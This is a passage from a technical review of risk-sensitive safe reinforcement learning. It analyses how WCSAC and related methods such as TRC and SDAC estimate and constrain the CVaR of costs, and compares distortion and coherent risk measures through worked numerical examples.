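The quadratic part of the Huber loss makes training easier, but it moves the loss's minimum away from the quantile. Rowland, Dadashi and colleagues explain in *Statistics and Samples in Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that an asymmetric squared loss is lowest at an expectile, which generalizes the mean as a quantile generalizes the median. An expectile depends on how far outcomes lie from it as well as how many lie on each side. The Huber loss gives a statistic between a quantile and an expectile, closer to an expectile when κ is large relative to the costs.

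For cost critics, κ = 1 can be large relative to the discounted costs. Yang and colleagues used this value in their Safety Gym experiments, where a budget of 25 per episode becomes about 2.5 after discounting. The table uses an invented state whose future discounted cost is 2.5 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. It compares the true values with those that minimise the quantile Huber loss at κ = 1, given perfect knowledge of the distribution.

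| Quantity | True value | Huber minimiser |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile at level 0.85 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Quantile at level 0.95 | 2.5 | 2.03 |
| CVaR at α = 0.1 | 2.5 | 2.02 |
| CVaR at α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Mean | 0.25 | 0.36 |

The loss pulls the high and low quantiles together, so the critic underestimates CVaR at α = 0.1 by 19% and overestimates the mean by 43%. It could therefore be too permissive with a strict tail constraint and too cautious with a constraint on the mean. In this example, the CVaR error is about half of κ, so reducing κ to 0.1 would shrink the error from 0.48 to 0.05.

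Repeated updates can make such errors worse, because each update builds its targets from earlier predictions. When Rowland and colleagues treated predicted expectiles as samples in this way, the learned distribution soon collapsed to a single value. They instead construct a distribution that has the predicted expectiles and take the targets from it. Yang and colleagues suggest using this method to reduce the Huber bias in WCSAC, but they didn't measure the bias or test the correction. Malekzadeh, Plataniotis and colleagues (2024) note in *A Robust Quantile Huber Loss With Interpretable Parameter Adjustment* that researchers often choose κ by rule of thumb. They derive a related loss whose threshold can follow the estimated noise in the data, and they tested it on Atari games and financial hedging.

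The critic would still be inexact without the Huber threshold. Rowland and colleagues prove that moments, such as the mean and the mean square, are the only statistics in a broad class that Bellman updates can learn exactly. Computing a quantile over several possible next states requires the full distribution at each state, and a finite set of quantiles captures only part of that distribution. The Gaussian critic's variance recursion avoids this error, but a variance gives much less information about the tail.

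### Quantiles in the wrong order

A network trained on each quantile level separately can predict a 0.95-quantile lower than its 0.9-quantile, which is impossible for true quantiles. Such crossings do not directly harm the training targets, because the loss treats the targets as an unordered set, but they do affect the CVaR estimate. Averaging the predictions at levels above 1 − α leaves out any high prediction that has ended up at a level just below 1 − α. Sorting the predictions first and averaging the highest ones never lowers the estimate and can raise it.

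Sorting puts the predicted quantiles in order but doesn't change the network that produced them. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) cites two methods that build the correct order into the critic: non-crossing quantile regression and monotonic splines, which are smooth curves that can't decrease.

### Pooling and truncating several critics

An actor trained against an imperfect critic tends to choose actions whose value the critic overestimates. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) counters this for reward by training several quantile critics, pooling and sorting their predictions, and dropping the highest ones before forming the targets. For cost, the dangerous error is underestimation, because the actor favours actions whose predicted cost is too low. Li and colleagues therefore drop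 the lowest predictions from a pool of five cost critics.

Truncation also makes an accurate critic overestimate cost. Dropping the five lowest of policy A's ten quantiles leaves four zeros and one 100, which raises the mean from 10 to 20. The targets then carry this increase back to earlier states. In the velocity tasks, Li and colleagues' agent ended with a test cost near zero, far below the budget, and they attribute part of this margin to truncation.

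Li and colleagues did not truncate in the navigation tasks, where costs and large rewards are rare, because dropping too many values can slow learning. Pooling still seemed to help. Over ten training runs per task, the error in the pooled critic's cost estimate approached zero, while the other off-policy methods, including quantile WCSAC, were too cautious or unstable. Early in training, however, even the pooled critic underestimated cost, and the agent exceeded the budget. Li and colleagues concluded that when costs are sparse, this underestimation is a bigger obstacle than the way the agent explores. They also warned that training on shared targets makes the critics more alike, so their disagreement, which guides the agent's exploration, may understate the uncertainty.

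### The first comparison with Gaussian critics

Yang and colleagues published the quantile form of WCSAC online in 2022 and in print in 2023. They first compared it with the Gaussian form in SpyGame, a toy problem in which a spy chooses a risk level between 0 and 1 for each mission. Riskier missions bring more information (the reward) and leave more traces (the cost). The average cost of a mission equals the chosen risk level.

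In the Spy-Unimodal version, every spy completes 100 missions, so the total cost is approximately normally distributed. At α = 0.1, both critics kept CVaR within the budget of 25. The quantile critic came closer to the limit, and the Gaussian critic was more conservative than necessary.

In Spy-Bimodal, spies retire after five missions if their average reward has not exceeded 0.15, which gives the cost distribution two peaks. The quantile critic met the cost budget of 15 at every α tested. The Gaussian critic met it only for α between 0.7 and 1, and its violations grew as α fell. Yang and colleagues attribute the violations to the normal approximation underestimating the tail.

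The rules of the game make that explanation doubtful. Even a spy who always chooses zero risk earns 0.25 per mission on average and has only about a 22% chance of early retirement, so most spies belong to the high-cost peak. If their costs are similar, the Gaussian formula with the correct mean and variance would overestimate CVaR at α = 0.1. The Gaussian critic's failure is therefore more likely due to errors in its learned mean or variance than to the assumed shape.

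In the larger test, on Safety Gym, Yang and colleagues trained each agent ten times on level 1 of PointGoal and CarButton, for 4.5 million steps per run, and pooled 1,000 test episodes. Both tasks have a budget of 25. In the agents' names, GS stands for the Gaussian critic, IQN for the quantile critic, and the number is α.

| Agent | PointGoal: mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | Return | CarButton: mean cost | CVaR at 0.5 | Return |
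|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-1.0 | 40.4 | 61.2 | 23.1 | 65.0 | 80.9 | 11.5 |
| GS-0.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 | 19.5 | 58.5 | 63.0 | 7.1 |
| IQN-1.0 | 23.4 | 28.7 | 15.5 | 24.0 | 32.3 | 1.4 |
| IQN-0.5 | 20.8 | 22.6 | 9.2 | 16.0 | 20.1 | 0.6 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 24.5 | 30.1 | 17.8 | 26.2 | 35.1 | 0.5 |

IQN-0.5 was the only agent with a CVaR within the budget on both tasks, but it gave up a lot of reward. Its return on PointGoal was 40% below that of IQN-1.0, and its return on CarButton was 0.6, compared with 21.4 for unconstrained SAC. On the simpler StaticEnv task, with a budget of 8, both critics met the tail constraint at α = 0.5, and the Gaussian agent had the higher return (0.66 against 0.40).

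Much of the improvement on PointGoal came from the quantile critic rather than the tail constraint. At α = 1, where only the mean is constrained, switching from the Gaussian critic (GS-1.0) to the quantile critic (IQN-1.0) lowered mean cost from 40.4 to 23.4. The same switch at α = 0.5 lowered it by about 16. Lowering α from 1 to 0.5 reduced mean cost by only about 3 with either critic. PPO-Lagrangian, which has no distributional critic, also kept its mean cost within the budget and earned more reward than IQN-1.0.

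The CVaR figures need more caution than the means. Yang and colleagues define CVaR at 0.5 as the average of the worst 500 episodes. For GS-0.5 on PointGoal, that average is 38.3, which means the other 500 episodes must have averaged 36.2. Such a narrow spread would be surprising in a task that randomizes the layout every episode. It also conflicts with the paper's description of the agent as producing only "some unsafe trajectories", since nearly all its episodes would have to be over the budget.

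The Gaussian agents probably failed because their critics underestimated the cost. On both tasks, the multipliers quickly fell to small values while the policies were still well over the budget, and a multiplier falls only when the estimated cost is below the limit. For GS-1.0, the error must have been in the estimated mean rather than the normal approximation, because the standard deviation has no weight at α = 1.

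Yang and colleagues suggest that quantile regression improves exploration and prevents overfitting, but they did not test this. The Huber loss may also have helped IQN-1.0 by inflating its estimate of the mean, as in the invented example above. Any inflation was probably small overall, because the agent's actual mean cost was 23.4, close to the limit.

A later experiment suggests that the failure of GS-1.0 was not inherent in its design. Keswani and colleagues trained SAC-Lagrangian, which is equivalent to GS-1.0, on the Safety-Gymnasium version of PointGoal1 with five seeds. It had a mean cost of 20.0, within the budget of 25, and a return of 15.0. Quantile WCSAC at α = 0.5 had a mean cost of 3.2 and a return of 5.5. Across their ten tasks, quantile WCSAC exceeded a mean cost of 25 only on Walker2d, where it averaged 29.1 and varied widely between seeds.

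## How the tail estimate changes the policy, and which tail it constrains

WCSAC trains the policy with a penalty on each action based on a cost critic's CVaR estimate. The average of this estimate over stored states raises or lowers the multiplier that weights the penalty. Evaluations report the CVaR of whole-episode cost, which differs from both the per-action estimate and its average, so a policy can satisfy the training constraint and still have an unsafe tail.

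### One iteration of WCSAC

Let Γ_α(s,a) be the critic's CVaR estimate, from either the Gaussian formula or the average of the upper quantiles. Yang and colleagues take the losses of SAC-Lagrangian and put this estimate in the place of the mean cost. The actor minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\beta\log\pi(a\mid s) - Q^r(s,a) + \lambda\,\Gamma_\alpha(s,a)\big]$$

and the multiplier minimises

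$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\big[\lambda\,(\bar d - \Gamma_\alpha(s,a))\big]$$

where 𝒟 is the replay buffer and d̄ is the budget converted to discounted units. An iteration has these steps:

1. The agent acts in the environment and stores the transitions in the buffer.
2. The algorithm draws a batch and updates the cost critic and two reward critics. It uses the lower of the two reward predictions, to counter overestimation.
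3. It samples a new action from the current policy at each state in the batch, computes Γ_α for that action, and updates the actor.
4. It updates the entropy weight β and the multiplier λ, which rises if the average Γ_α exceeds d̄.
5. It moves the target networks slightly towards the trained critics.

Suppose two actions in the same state have a mean cost of 2 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 3. The riskier action has a reward value of 11 and the other has 10. With a penalty on mean cost, the actor prefers the riskier action at any λ. At α = 0.1, a Gaussian critic gives CVaRs of 2.9 and 7.3, so the actor prefers the safer action once λ exceeds about 0.23.

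Only the differences in Γ_α between actions affect this choice, so if the critic underestimated CVaR by the same amount for every action, the ranking at a given λ would not change. But the multiplier depends on the absolute level of Γ_α, and the same error would make it fall while the policy was still over the budget. This happened to the Gaussian agents on PointGoal and CarButton.

The way WCSAC stores the multiplier may make recovery harder. Yang and colleagues keep λ positive by training an unrestricted number θ and setting λ = log(1 + e^θ). This function has slope 1 − e^(−λ), so a small change in θ moves a multiplier of 0.01 only about a hundredth as far as it moves a large one. They usually give the multiplier a higher learning rate than the networks, but concluded that the Gaussian agents' multipliers still updated too slowly in the complex tasks.

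### Three quantities called the tail

Tetteh and Fleming warn that the risk quantities in training and evaluation are not interchangeable. Three of them are easy to confuse:

| Quantity | Measured from | Discounted | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR of future cost at one state and action | that state and action | yes | penalty in the actor's loss |
| Average of those CVaRs over the buffer | all stored states | yes | WCSAC's multiplier |
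| CVaR of whole-episode cost | the start of each episode | no | evaluation |

Yang and colleagues define a policy as safe if Γ_α is within the budget at every state and action along its path. The single multiplier λ enforces a weaker condition because it responds to the average across states, so harmless states can offset dangerous ones.

They also acknowledge that the constraint should apply to starting states, not buffer states. They justify using buffer states when discounting is strong or episodes are very long, because every visited state can then count as a new start, and they report that this works well in practice in other cases. The buffer also contains states that older policies visited, although this mismatch shrinks as training continues.

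### Why averaging CVaRs can hide the tail

A formula by Rockafellar and Uryasev shows what averaging does. Bäuerle and Ott (2011), in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*, use it as the basis of their method:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu)_+\big]\Big\}$$

Here (x)₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The minimum occurs at ν = VaR.

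Let S be whatever the critic can condition on at the start of an episode, such as the layout, and let ν* be the VaR of all episodes pooled together. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \mathbb{E}_S\Big[\nu^* + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-\nu^*)_+ \mid S\big]\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C\mid S)\big]$$

The inequality holds because each layout's CVaR uses the ν that gives the lowest value for that layout, so ν* can't give a lower one. The average of the separate layouts' CVaRs is therefore never higher than the CVaR of the pooled episodes.

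Suppose half of all layouts always cost 0 and the other half always cost 20. Each layout's CVaR equals its fixed cost, so the average CVaR is 10. Half of all episodes cost 20, so the pooled CVaR at α = 0.1 is 20. With a budget of 15, the policy satisfies the averaged constraint but violates the pooled one.

For policy A, which incurs a cost of 100 in 10% of episodes, the gap depends on how well the state predicts the episode's cost. If every layout carries the same 10% risk, each layout's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 100, and so is the average. If a tenth of the layouts always incur a cost of 100 and the rest incur none, the average CVaR is 10, the same as the mean cost. Giving the critic a more informative state therefore weakens the averaged constraint, even though the distribution of episode costs is the same. In Safety Gym, the robot's lidar readings of nearby objects should capture part of the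 variation between layouts.

The inequality also holds for states from the buffer, but the pooled quantity is then the discounted cost from a random stored state. This cost can be higher or lower than the cost of an episode after budget conversion, so the buffer average has no fixed relation to the CVaR reported in evaluations.

### What the converted budget measures

WCSAC converts the usual budget of 25 into a discounted budget of about 2.5. Discounted to the start of the episode, a burst of 25 unit costs totals almost nine times the converted budget if it starts immediately, but only 0.15, or 6% of that budget, if it starts 500 steps later.

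Averaging over the buffer removes most of this dependence on timing. A unit cost at step t adds 1 to the cost-return at step t, 0.99 to the cost-return one step earlier, and so on. For a cost a few hundred steps into the episode, the total is nearly 100. Dividing by 1,000 stored states gives 0.1 per unit cost, so the burst at step 500 raises the average by about 2.5, which is the converted budget. Only costs near the start count for much less, because few states precede them, and a burst in the first 25 steps raises the average by 0.3.

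The conversion therefore works fairly well for a constraint on the mean, provided that the buffer reflects the current policy. It works less well for the tail, because discounting concentrates each cost-return on the next few hundred steps, and random variation averages out less over that span than over all 1,000 steps. Suppose every step independently costs 1 with probability 0.0125. Episode costs then have a mean of 12.5 and a CVaR of about 19 at α = 0.1, well below the limit of 25. The discounted cost-return has a mean of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.79, and a Gaussian critic with this mean and standard deviation gives a CVaR of 2.63, above the converted limit of 2.5.

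WCSAC can therefore be too strict when costs fluctuate independently within episodes and too lenient when costs differ between layouts, and changing α can't correct both errors.

### Why CVaR at every backup gives a different answer

CVaR could instead enter the learning rule itself, at every Bellman backup:

$$D_\alpha(s,a) = \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha\big[c(s,a) + \gamma\, D_\alpha(S',A')\big]$$

This is nested CVaR, also called dynamic CVaR, while the CVaR of the total cost is called static. *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes* (2009) developed the theory for nested measures, including a provably convergent policy iteration method. Nested measures have the advantage of being time-consistent, which means the best action depends on the current state and not on how the agent got there. *On the Approximation and Convergence of Distributional Policy Gradient Algorithms*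 (2024) notes that static measures are often easier to interpret.

The nested version applies CVaR at every step to a value that is already a CVaR, so its pessimism compounds. If each of 1,000 steps independently costs 1 with probability 0.1, the static CVaR of the undiscounted total at α = 0.1 is about 117. Each step on its own has a CVaR of 1, so the nested value is 1,000, which is the total if every step costs 1. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this compounding as a drawback of dynamic risk.

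Nested CVaR can also underestimate static CVaR. Suppose 90% of episodes lead to a state with a 5% chance of a cost of 100 and otherwise no cost, and the other 10% lead to a state with a certain cost of 50. Both states have a CVaR of 50 at α = 0.1, so the nested CVaR is 50. But the worst 10% of all episodes consists of the 4.5% that cost 100 and another 5.5% that cost 50, so the static CVaR is 72.5.

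A common strategy is to learn the full distribution and then choose the action with the best CVaR at each backup. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this can fail to find the best policy for either version of CVaR. One of their counterexamples, restated with costs, has two steps. The first step has a cost of 10 with probability 0.2. At the second, the agent can take the same gamble again or accept a certain cost of 9.5.

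At α = 0.1, the second gamble has a CVaR of 10 when judged alone, so the agent chooses the fixed cost of 9.5 instead, and the total cost has a CVaR of 19.5. Gambling again would have given a total CVaR of only 14, because both gambles go wrong in just 4% of episodes, and the worst tenth therefore consists of 4% at a cost of 20 and 6% at a cost of 10. Choosing the fixed cost lowers the CVaR of the remaining cost by 0.5 but raises that of the total by 5.5.

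WCSAC's critic avoids the nesting error by backing up the whole cost distribution under the current policy and computing CVaR only afterwards. An accurate critic would therefore give the correct static CVaR from each state and action. But the actor lowers that CVaR separately at each state, ignoring the cost already incurred, and comparing actions this way fails in the counterexample. Lim and Malik's proof doesn't cover an actor that also weighs reward, but the same conflict between local and total CVaR can arise. Yang and colleagues list the lack of a convergence proof among their method's limitations.

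The theory in *Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Control* (Enwerem, Puranic and colleagues, 2025) puts CVaR inside the backup. An operator replaces the distribution of future violation costs with its CVaR, and the paper proves that applying this operator repeatedly converges to a unique result under the paper's assumptions. The tested algorithm instead adds a penalty to the quantile loss, based on the CVaR of violation costs in the sampled batch. The penalty uses costs at individual steps, not totals, and does not distinguish between states.

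In 100 test episodes of a navigation task, their agent reached 448 goals, compared with 239 for plain quantile learning and 329 for a version that penalised the mean. Average violation costs were nearly the same, between 0.05 and 0.06. The agents with α = 0.1 and α = 0.05 had identical results. The experiment is poor evidence for the CVaR penalty, because the stored costs don't depend on the network's parameters, so the penalty as written would have no gradient to train them.

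### Adding the cost already incurred to the state

Suppose the tail of total cost begins at 20. An agent that has incurred 5 can incur another 15 without adding to the tail. Once it has passed 20, every further unit adds to the tail, so it should minimise expected further cost. The right action therefore depends on past cost, which ordinary states do not include.

Bäuerle and Ott give a small example of the resulting inconsistency. An agent faces two decisions. One option at the first decision leads with probability 0.5 to a state with a guaranteed discounted cost of 0.4, and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. The agent then chooses between a discounted cost of 0 and one of 0.2. At α = 0.5, the plan has a CVaR of 0.4 whichever it chooses, because the 0.4 outcome already fills the worst half of the distribution. A plan can therefore be optimal at the outset even if it incurs an unnecessary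 cost of 0.2 at the second decision.

Their solution adds a running threshold s to the state. In the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, ν can be fixed first, which leaves the problem of minimising the expected excess of total cost over ν. The threshold starts at ν and changes after each step:

$$s_{t+1} = \frac{s_t - c_t}{\gamma}$$

Subtracting the cost from the threshold gives the amount that remains, and dividing by γ converts that amount to the units of the next step. When the state includes the threshold, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with a valid Bellman equation. Bäuerle and Ott prove that, under standard conditions, an optimal policy exists that needs no information about the past beyond the current threshold. An outer search then finds the best starting threshold.

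In a demonstration of the method, a gambler starts with 5 units and plays five games, each with an 80% chance of winning. With α = 0.88, the best policy bets everything each time and ends with either 0 or 160 units. With α = 0.025, the best policy never bets. With α = 0.34, the worst 34% of outcomes average 8.2 units under the best policy and 0 under the policy that bets everything.

The method takes a lot of computation even at this scale, because it must solve a complete decision process for every candidate threshold and the function to minimise is generally not convex. Discounting also causes a safety problem. If costs are at most 1 per step and the threshold starts at 2.5, the threshold for an agent with no costs so far rises to 100 after about 367 steps. Its future costs then have a discounted total of at most 100, so it could violate the constraint at every remaining step without adding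 to the tail. An undiscounted threshold avoids this over a fixed number of steps, and Bäuerle and Ott's finite-horizon results allow γ = 1.

*Risk-averse autonomous systems* (2021) traces the enlarged state back to at least 1977. *Sample Complexity for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Optimal Control* (2026) also adds accumulated cost to the state. Learning with an enlarged state is difficult because of the data it requires. Lim and Malik point out that an agent may need to experience the same transition many times under different thresholds. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) identifies sparse learning signals as another weakness of the approach. In Bäuerle and Ott's formulation, for example, the whole penalty arrives at the end of the episode.

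To avoid learning a separate distribution for every threshold, Lim and Malik learn one per state and action and use a moving threshold to choose between actions. In the two-step example, the moving threshold lets the agent distinguish a first step with a cost of 10 from one with no cost. Their theory covers problems in which some optimal policy needs only the current state, and they leave convergence as an open question. *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) adds that the threshold comes from the learned distribution, so errors in that distribution can lead to the wrong policy.

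A CVaR constraint can use the same enlarged state. For a fixed λ and ν, the agent receives its usual reward and, at the end of the episode, a penalty of λ/α for each unit of accumulated cost above ν. WCSAC does not include past cost in its state, so its actor has the same action distribution for two agents with the same current observation, even if one has used up its budget and the other has incurred no cost.

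### Driving the multiplier with episode costs

A simpler change keeps the actor's penalty unchanged and updates the multiplier from the costs of completed episodes. These costs are undiscounted and pooled across all layouts, so the multiplier responds to the quantity reported in evaluations. Tetteh and Fleming tested this with the ten most recent training episodes, and Keswani and colleagues' SL-SAC algorithm also combines an episode-based multiplier with a quantile critic.

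Ten episodes give a very noisy estimate. At α = 0.1, the empirical CVaR is the highest of the ten costs. For policy A, 35% of ten-episode windows contain no costly episode, so the estimate is 0 in those windows and 100 in the others. Its average is 65, well below the true CVaR of 100. For policy B, which costs 1,000 in 1% of episodes, 90% of windows contain no costly episode. A longer window would reduce the noise, but more of its episodes would come from outdated policies.

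The multiplier also carries no information about which actions cause the costs in the tail. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's variants, the actor's penalty still uses a critic of mean cost, so a bad tail only increases the weight on mean cost. Another variant uses episode costs for the multiplier and a quantile critic for the penalty, so the penalty reflects the risk in each state.

For their main algorithm, Tetteh and Fleming fixed the multiplier for each task. In a single run on Ant, an adaptive multiplier gave a training return of 2,715 at 688,000 steps, but the final policy had a return of −628. With a fixed multiplier, the average final return over three runs was 2,656. One run is too few to show that fixed multipliers are better in general, and using one means that the penalty must again be chosen in advance. The fixed multipliers ranged from 0.06 in navigation to 30 in locomotion, largely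 because the reward scales differ.

### Trust-region updates

Trust-region methods such as CPO solve a small constrained problem at each update, so no multiplier carries over from one update to the next. Kim and Oh (2022) adopted this approach in *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk*, partly because large violations early in training can raise WCSAC's multiplier so high that the policy becomes too conservative.

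Their algorithm, off-policy TRC, uses the Gaussian formula but applies it to the cost-return from the whole distribution of starting states:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx J_C + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{J_S - J_C^2}$$

$J_C$ and $J_S$ are the mean and mean square of the discounted cost-return. The algorithm averages both over starting states before computing the variance, so the variance includes differences between layouts. In the example where half the layouts have a cost of 0 and half have a cost of 20, ignoring discounting, the mean and standard deviation are both 10, and the formula gives 27.6 at α = 0.1. This is above the true value of 20 because the costs are not normally distributed, but averaging the way WCSAC does gives only 10.

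This constraint accounts for variation between layouts but gives little weight to late costs, while WCSAC has roughly the opposite problem. Kim and Oh set a limit per step and divide it by 1 − γ, so a limit of 0.025 becomes 2.5, the same as in WCSAC. Because they discount cost from the start of the episode, the burst that begins at step 500 contributes only 0.15.

To use old data, off-policy TRC predicts how a candidate policy π′ would change the mean cost:

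$$J_C^{\mu,\pi}(\pi') = J_C(\pi) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{d^\mu,\mu}\left[\frac{\pi'(a\mid s)}{\mu(a\mid s)}\,A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here μ is the policy that collected the data, and d^μ is the discounted distribution of states it visited. The cost advantage $A_C^\pi$ is an action's expected cost minus the current policy's average cost in that state. The ratio gives more weight to actions the candidate policy would take more often. A similar expression predicts the mean square.

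Under the Gaussian assumption, Kim and Oh prove an upper bound on the resulting CVaR, with an error term that shrinks to zero as the candidate approaches the current policy. They drop this term in practice because it would make updates too small, and limit the size of each update instead. The limit tightens as the current policy moves away from the stored data. If their measure of that distance equals the full trust-region size, the limit falls to 38% of its usual size. If no update within the limit meets the constraint, the algorithm minimises the estimated CVaR and ignores reward.

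*Trust Region-Based Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Constraints* (Kim, Lee and Oh, 2023) extends this approach to several constraints with an algorithm called SDAC. SDAC learns quantiles but uses them only to compute a mean and mean square, then applies the same formula as TRC. It trains the critics on a weighted mixture of targets computed over one, two or more steps. Longer targets depend less on the critic's own predictions, which reduces bias but increases variance. In the paper's test, putting more weight on longer targets reduced both violations and reward.

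When no permitted update meets every constraint, SDAC finds the smallest step that, under a linear approximation, improves all the violated constraints without violating the others. Kim and colleagues prove that such steps reach a safe policy in finite time, under assumptions that include convex constraints. With neural network policies, the constraints generally aren't convex.

The SDAC paper compares SDAC with four other methods on goal and button tasks for the Point and Car robots in Safety Gym, with five training runs per method. It counts a violation whenever the sum of costs exceeds the threshold. At α = 0.25, SDAC met its cost limit on all four tasks and had on average 1.78 times fewer violations than the next best method. At α = 1, its cost was close to the limit except on the Car button task, where it was too high. Lowering α to 0.25 on that task gave the fewest violations and the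 highest reward of any method tested.

WCSAC's cost barely changed between the two risk levels. Kim and colleagues attribute this to its constraining an average of CVaRs instead of the CVaR of total cost. The inequality for pooled episodes makes that explanation plausible, but comparing WCSAC with SDAC does not isolate the effect of the constraint, because the two methods also differ in their critic targets and policy updates.

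Another set of SDAC experiments covered legged locomotion with three robots and three constraints: balance, body height and the timing of foot contacts. SDAC met all the constraints in 1.93 times fewer steps than the next best method. These experiments used α = 1, so they are evidence that SDAC can handle several constraints at once, but they don't test its control of the tail.

The mean-plus-deviation constraint can also penalise an improvement. Suppose the budget is 25 and a policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, which satisfies the constraint. If a tenth of its episodes instead have zero cost, the mean falls to 22.5 but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 7.5. At α = 0.25, the formula gives 32, so the better policy violates the constraint, although its true CVaR is still 25. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the measure may reduce uncertainty rather than risk. They could have constrained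 CVaR directly by learning ν in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, but earlier experiments had found that this extra variable could destabilise training.

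## Risk measures other than CVaR

CVaR at α = 0.1 gives policies A and B the same score of 100, although B's bad episodes cost ten times as much as A's. It weights every outcome in the worst tenth equally and gives the rest no weight. Other risk measures weight the quantiles of cost differently, and a quantile critic can compute them from the same predictions.

### Weighting the quantiles

A distortion risk measure is a weighted average of quantiles:

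$$\rho_w(C) = \int_0^1 F_C^{-1}(u)\,w(u)\,du$$

The weights w(u) are never negative and average to 1. For CVaR, they are 1/α in the worst α fraction of outcomes and 0 elsewhere. If the weights never fall as u rises, the measure is also a spectral risk measure. *Beyond CVaR* (Moghimi and Ku, 2025) describes a spectral measure equivalently as an average of CVaRs at different risk levels. For example, a designer could constrain half the mean plus half the CVaR at α = 0.01.

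When the quantile levels are fixed, the algorithm multiplies each prediction by the total weight of its interval and adds the results. With an implicit quantile network (IQN), it can instead draw more levels where the weight is high. Dabney and colleagues draw τ uniformly between 0 and 1 and ask the network for the quantile at a transformed level h(τ). The quantile loss stays the same. Besides CVaR, they tested or proposed these transformations:

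$$\text{Wang:}\quad h(\tau) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\tau) + \eta\big)$$

$$\text{Power:}\quad h(\tau) = \tau^{1/(1+\eta)}, \quad \eta \ge 0$$

$$\text{Prospect:}\quad h(\tau) = \frac{\tau^\eta}{\big(\tau^\eta + (1-\tau)^\eta\big)^{1/\eta}}$$

In the Wang transform, a cautious agent uses a negative η for reward, because low outcomes are bad, and a positive η for cost. The power formula above is also the version that is cautious about cost.

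If the highest cost occurs with probability p, the Wang transform gives it a weight of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + η). With η = 0.75, policy A's 10% chance of a cost of 100 is weighted as 29.8%, and policy B's 1% chance of a cost of 1,000 as 5.75%. The scores are 29.8 for A and 57.5 for B, so A would meet a budget of 50 and B would exceed it.

| Measure | Policy A | Policy B | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 | yes |
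| VaR, α = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| CVaR, α = 0.1 | 100 | 100 | yes |
| Wang, η = 0.75 | 29.8 | 57.5 | yes |
| Power, η = 2 | 27.1 | 29.7 | yes |
| Power, η = 9 | 65.1 | 95.6 | yes |
| Half mean, half CVaR at α = 0.01 | 55 | 505 | yes |
| Prospect, η = 0.71, as sampled | 3.0 | 1.0 | no |

When η is a whole number, the power measure is the expected highest cost among η + 1 independent episodes. With η = 2, three episodes seldom include one of B's bad ones, so its value barely differs between the two policies. The power measure's weights never exceed η + 1, while the Wang weights have no upper limit. At η = 0.75, the Wang weights are about 0.76 at the median, 2.0 at the 0.9-quantile, 4.3 at the 0.99-quantile and 7.7 at the 0.999-quantile.

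The prospect formula comes from cumulative prospect theory, a psychological account of how people overweight small chances of extreme outcomes. The theory applies the formula to probabilities, so a 10% chance counts as about 17% and a 1% chance as 3.6%. Dabney and colleagues instead apply it to the sampled levels, which moves them towards the middle and shrinks both tails. Their paper treats the two operations as the same, but weighting by h and sampling at h(τ) are inverses of each other. A cost constraint that used the sampled version would be more lenient towards A and B than a constraint on the mean.

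Changing the risk measure helps only if the critic has learned the relevant part of the distribution. With 32 fixed quantiles, the highest level is 0.984, so even a perfectly trained critic would predict zero for all of policy B's quantiles, and every measure in the table would then be zero.

The choice of measure matters even less with a Gaussian critic. Every distortion measure of a normal distribution is the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, and for the Wang transform the constant is η. With a Gaussian critic, a Wang constraint with η = 0.75 is therefore the same as a CVaR constraint at α ≈ 0.53, even though the two measures differ considerably on policies A and B.

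### Coherence

In 1999, Artzner and colleagues set out four conditions for a coherent risk measure. If one policy costs at least as much as another in every outcome, its risk must be at least as high. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome must add the same amount to the risk, and doubling every cost must double the risk. The risk of the sum of two costs must not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

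Every distortion measure meets the first three conditions, but only spectral measures always meet the last one. VaR fails it, as an example shows. Suppose a robot faces two independent hazards, each of which costs 100 in 6% of episodes. At α = 0.1, each hazard alone has a VaR of 0. At least one of them strikes in 11.6% of episodes, so together they have a VaR of 100. An engineer who used VaR to check each hazard separately would miss this risk. CVaR is 60 for each hazard and about 104 for both together, which is below the sum of 120.

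Weights that increase with the quantile level also prevent a policy from appearing safer by making its bad episodes worse. If the weight decreases from one quantile level to a higher one, a policy can lower its measured risk by moving cost from episodes at the lower level to equally common episodes at the higher one. For example, VaR at α = 0.1 puts all its weight on a single quantile. It assigns a risk of 20 to a policy that incurs a cost of 20 in every episode, but a risk of 0 to a policy that incurs a cost of 1,000 in 9% of episodes and nothing otherwise.

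*Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that spectral risk measures are coherent. These include CVaR, the Wang transform with a positive shift and the power measure above. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* points out that the mean-plus-deviation measure SDAC constrains is not coherent, because removing cost from some episodes can raise its value.

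### A general constraint on the learned distribution

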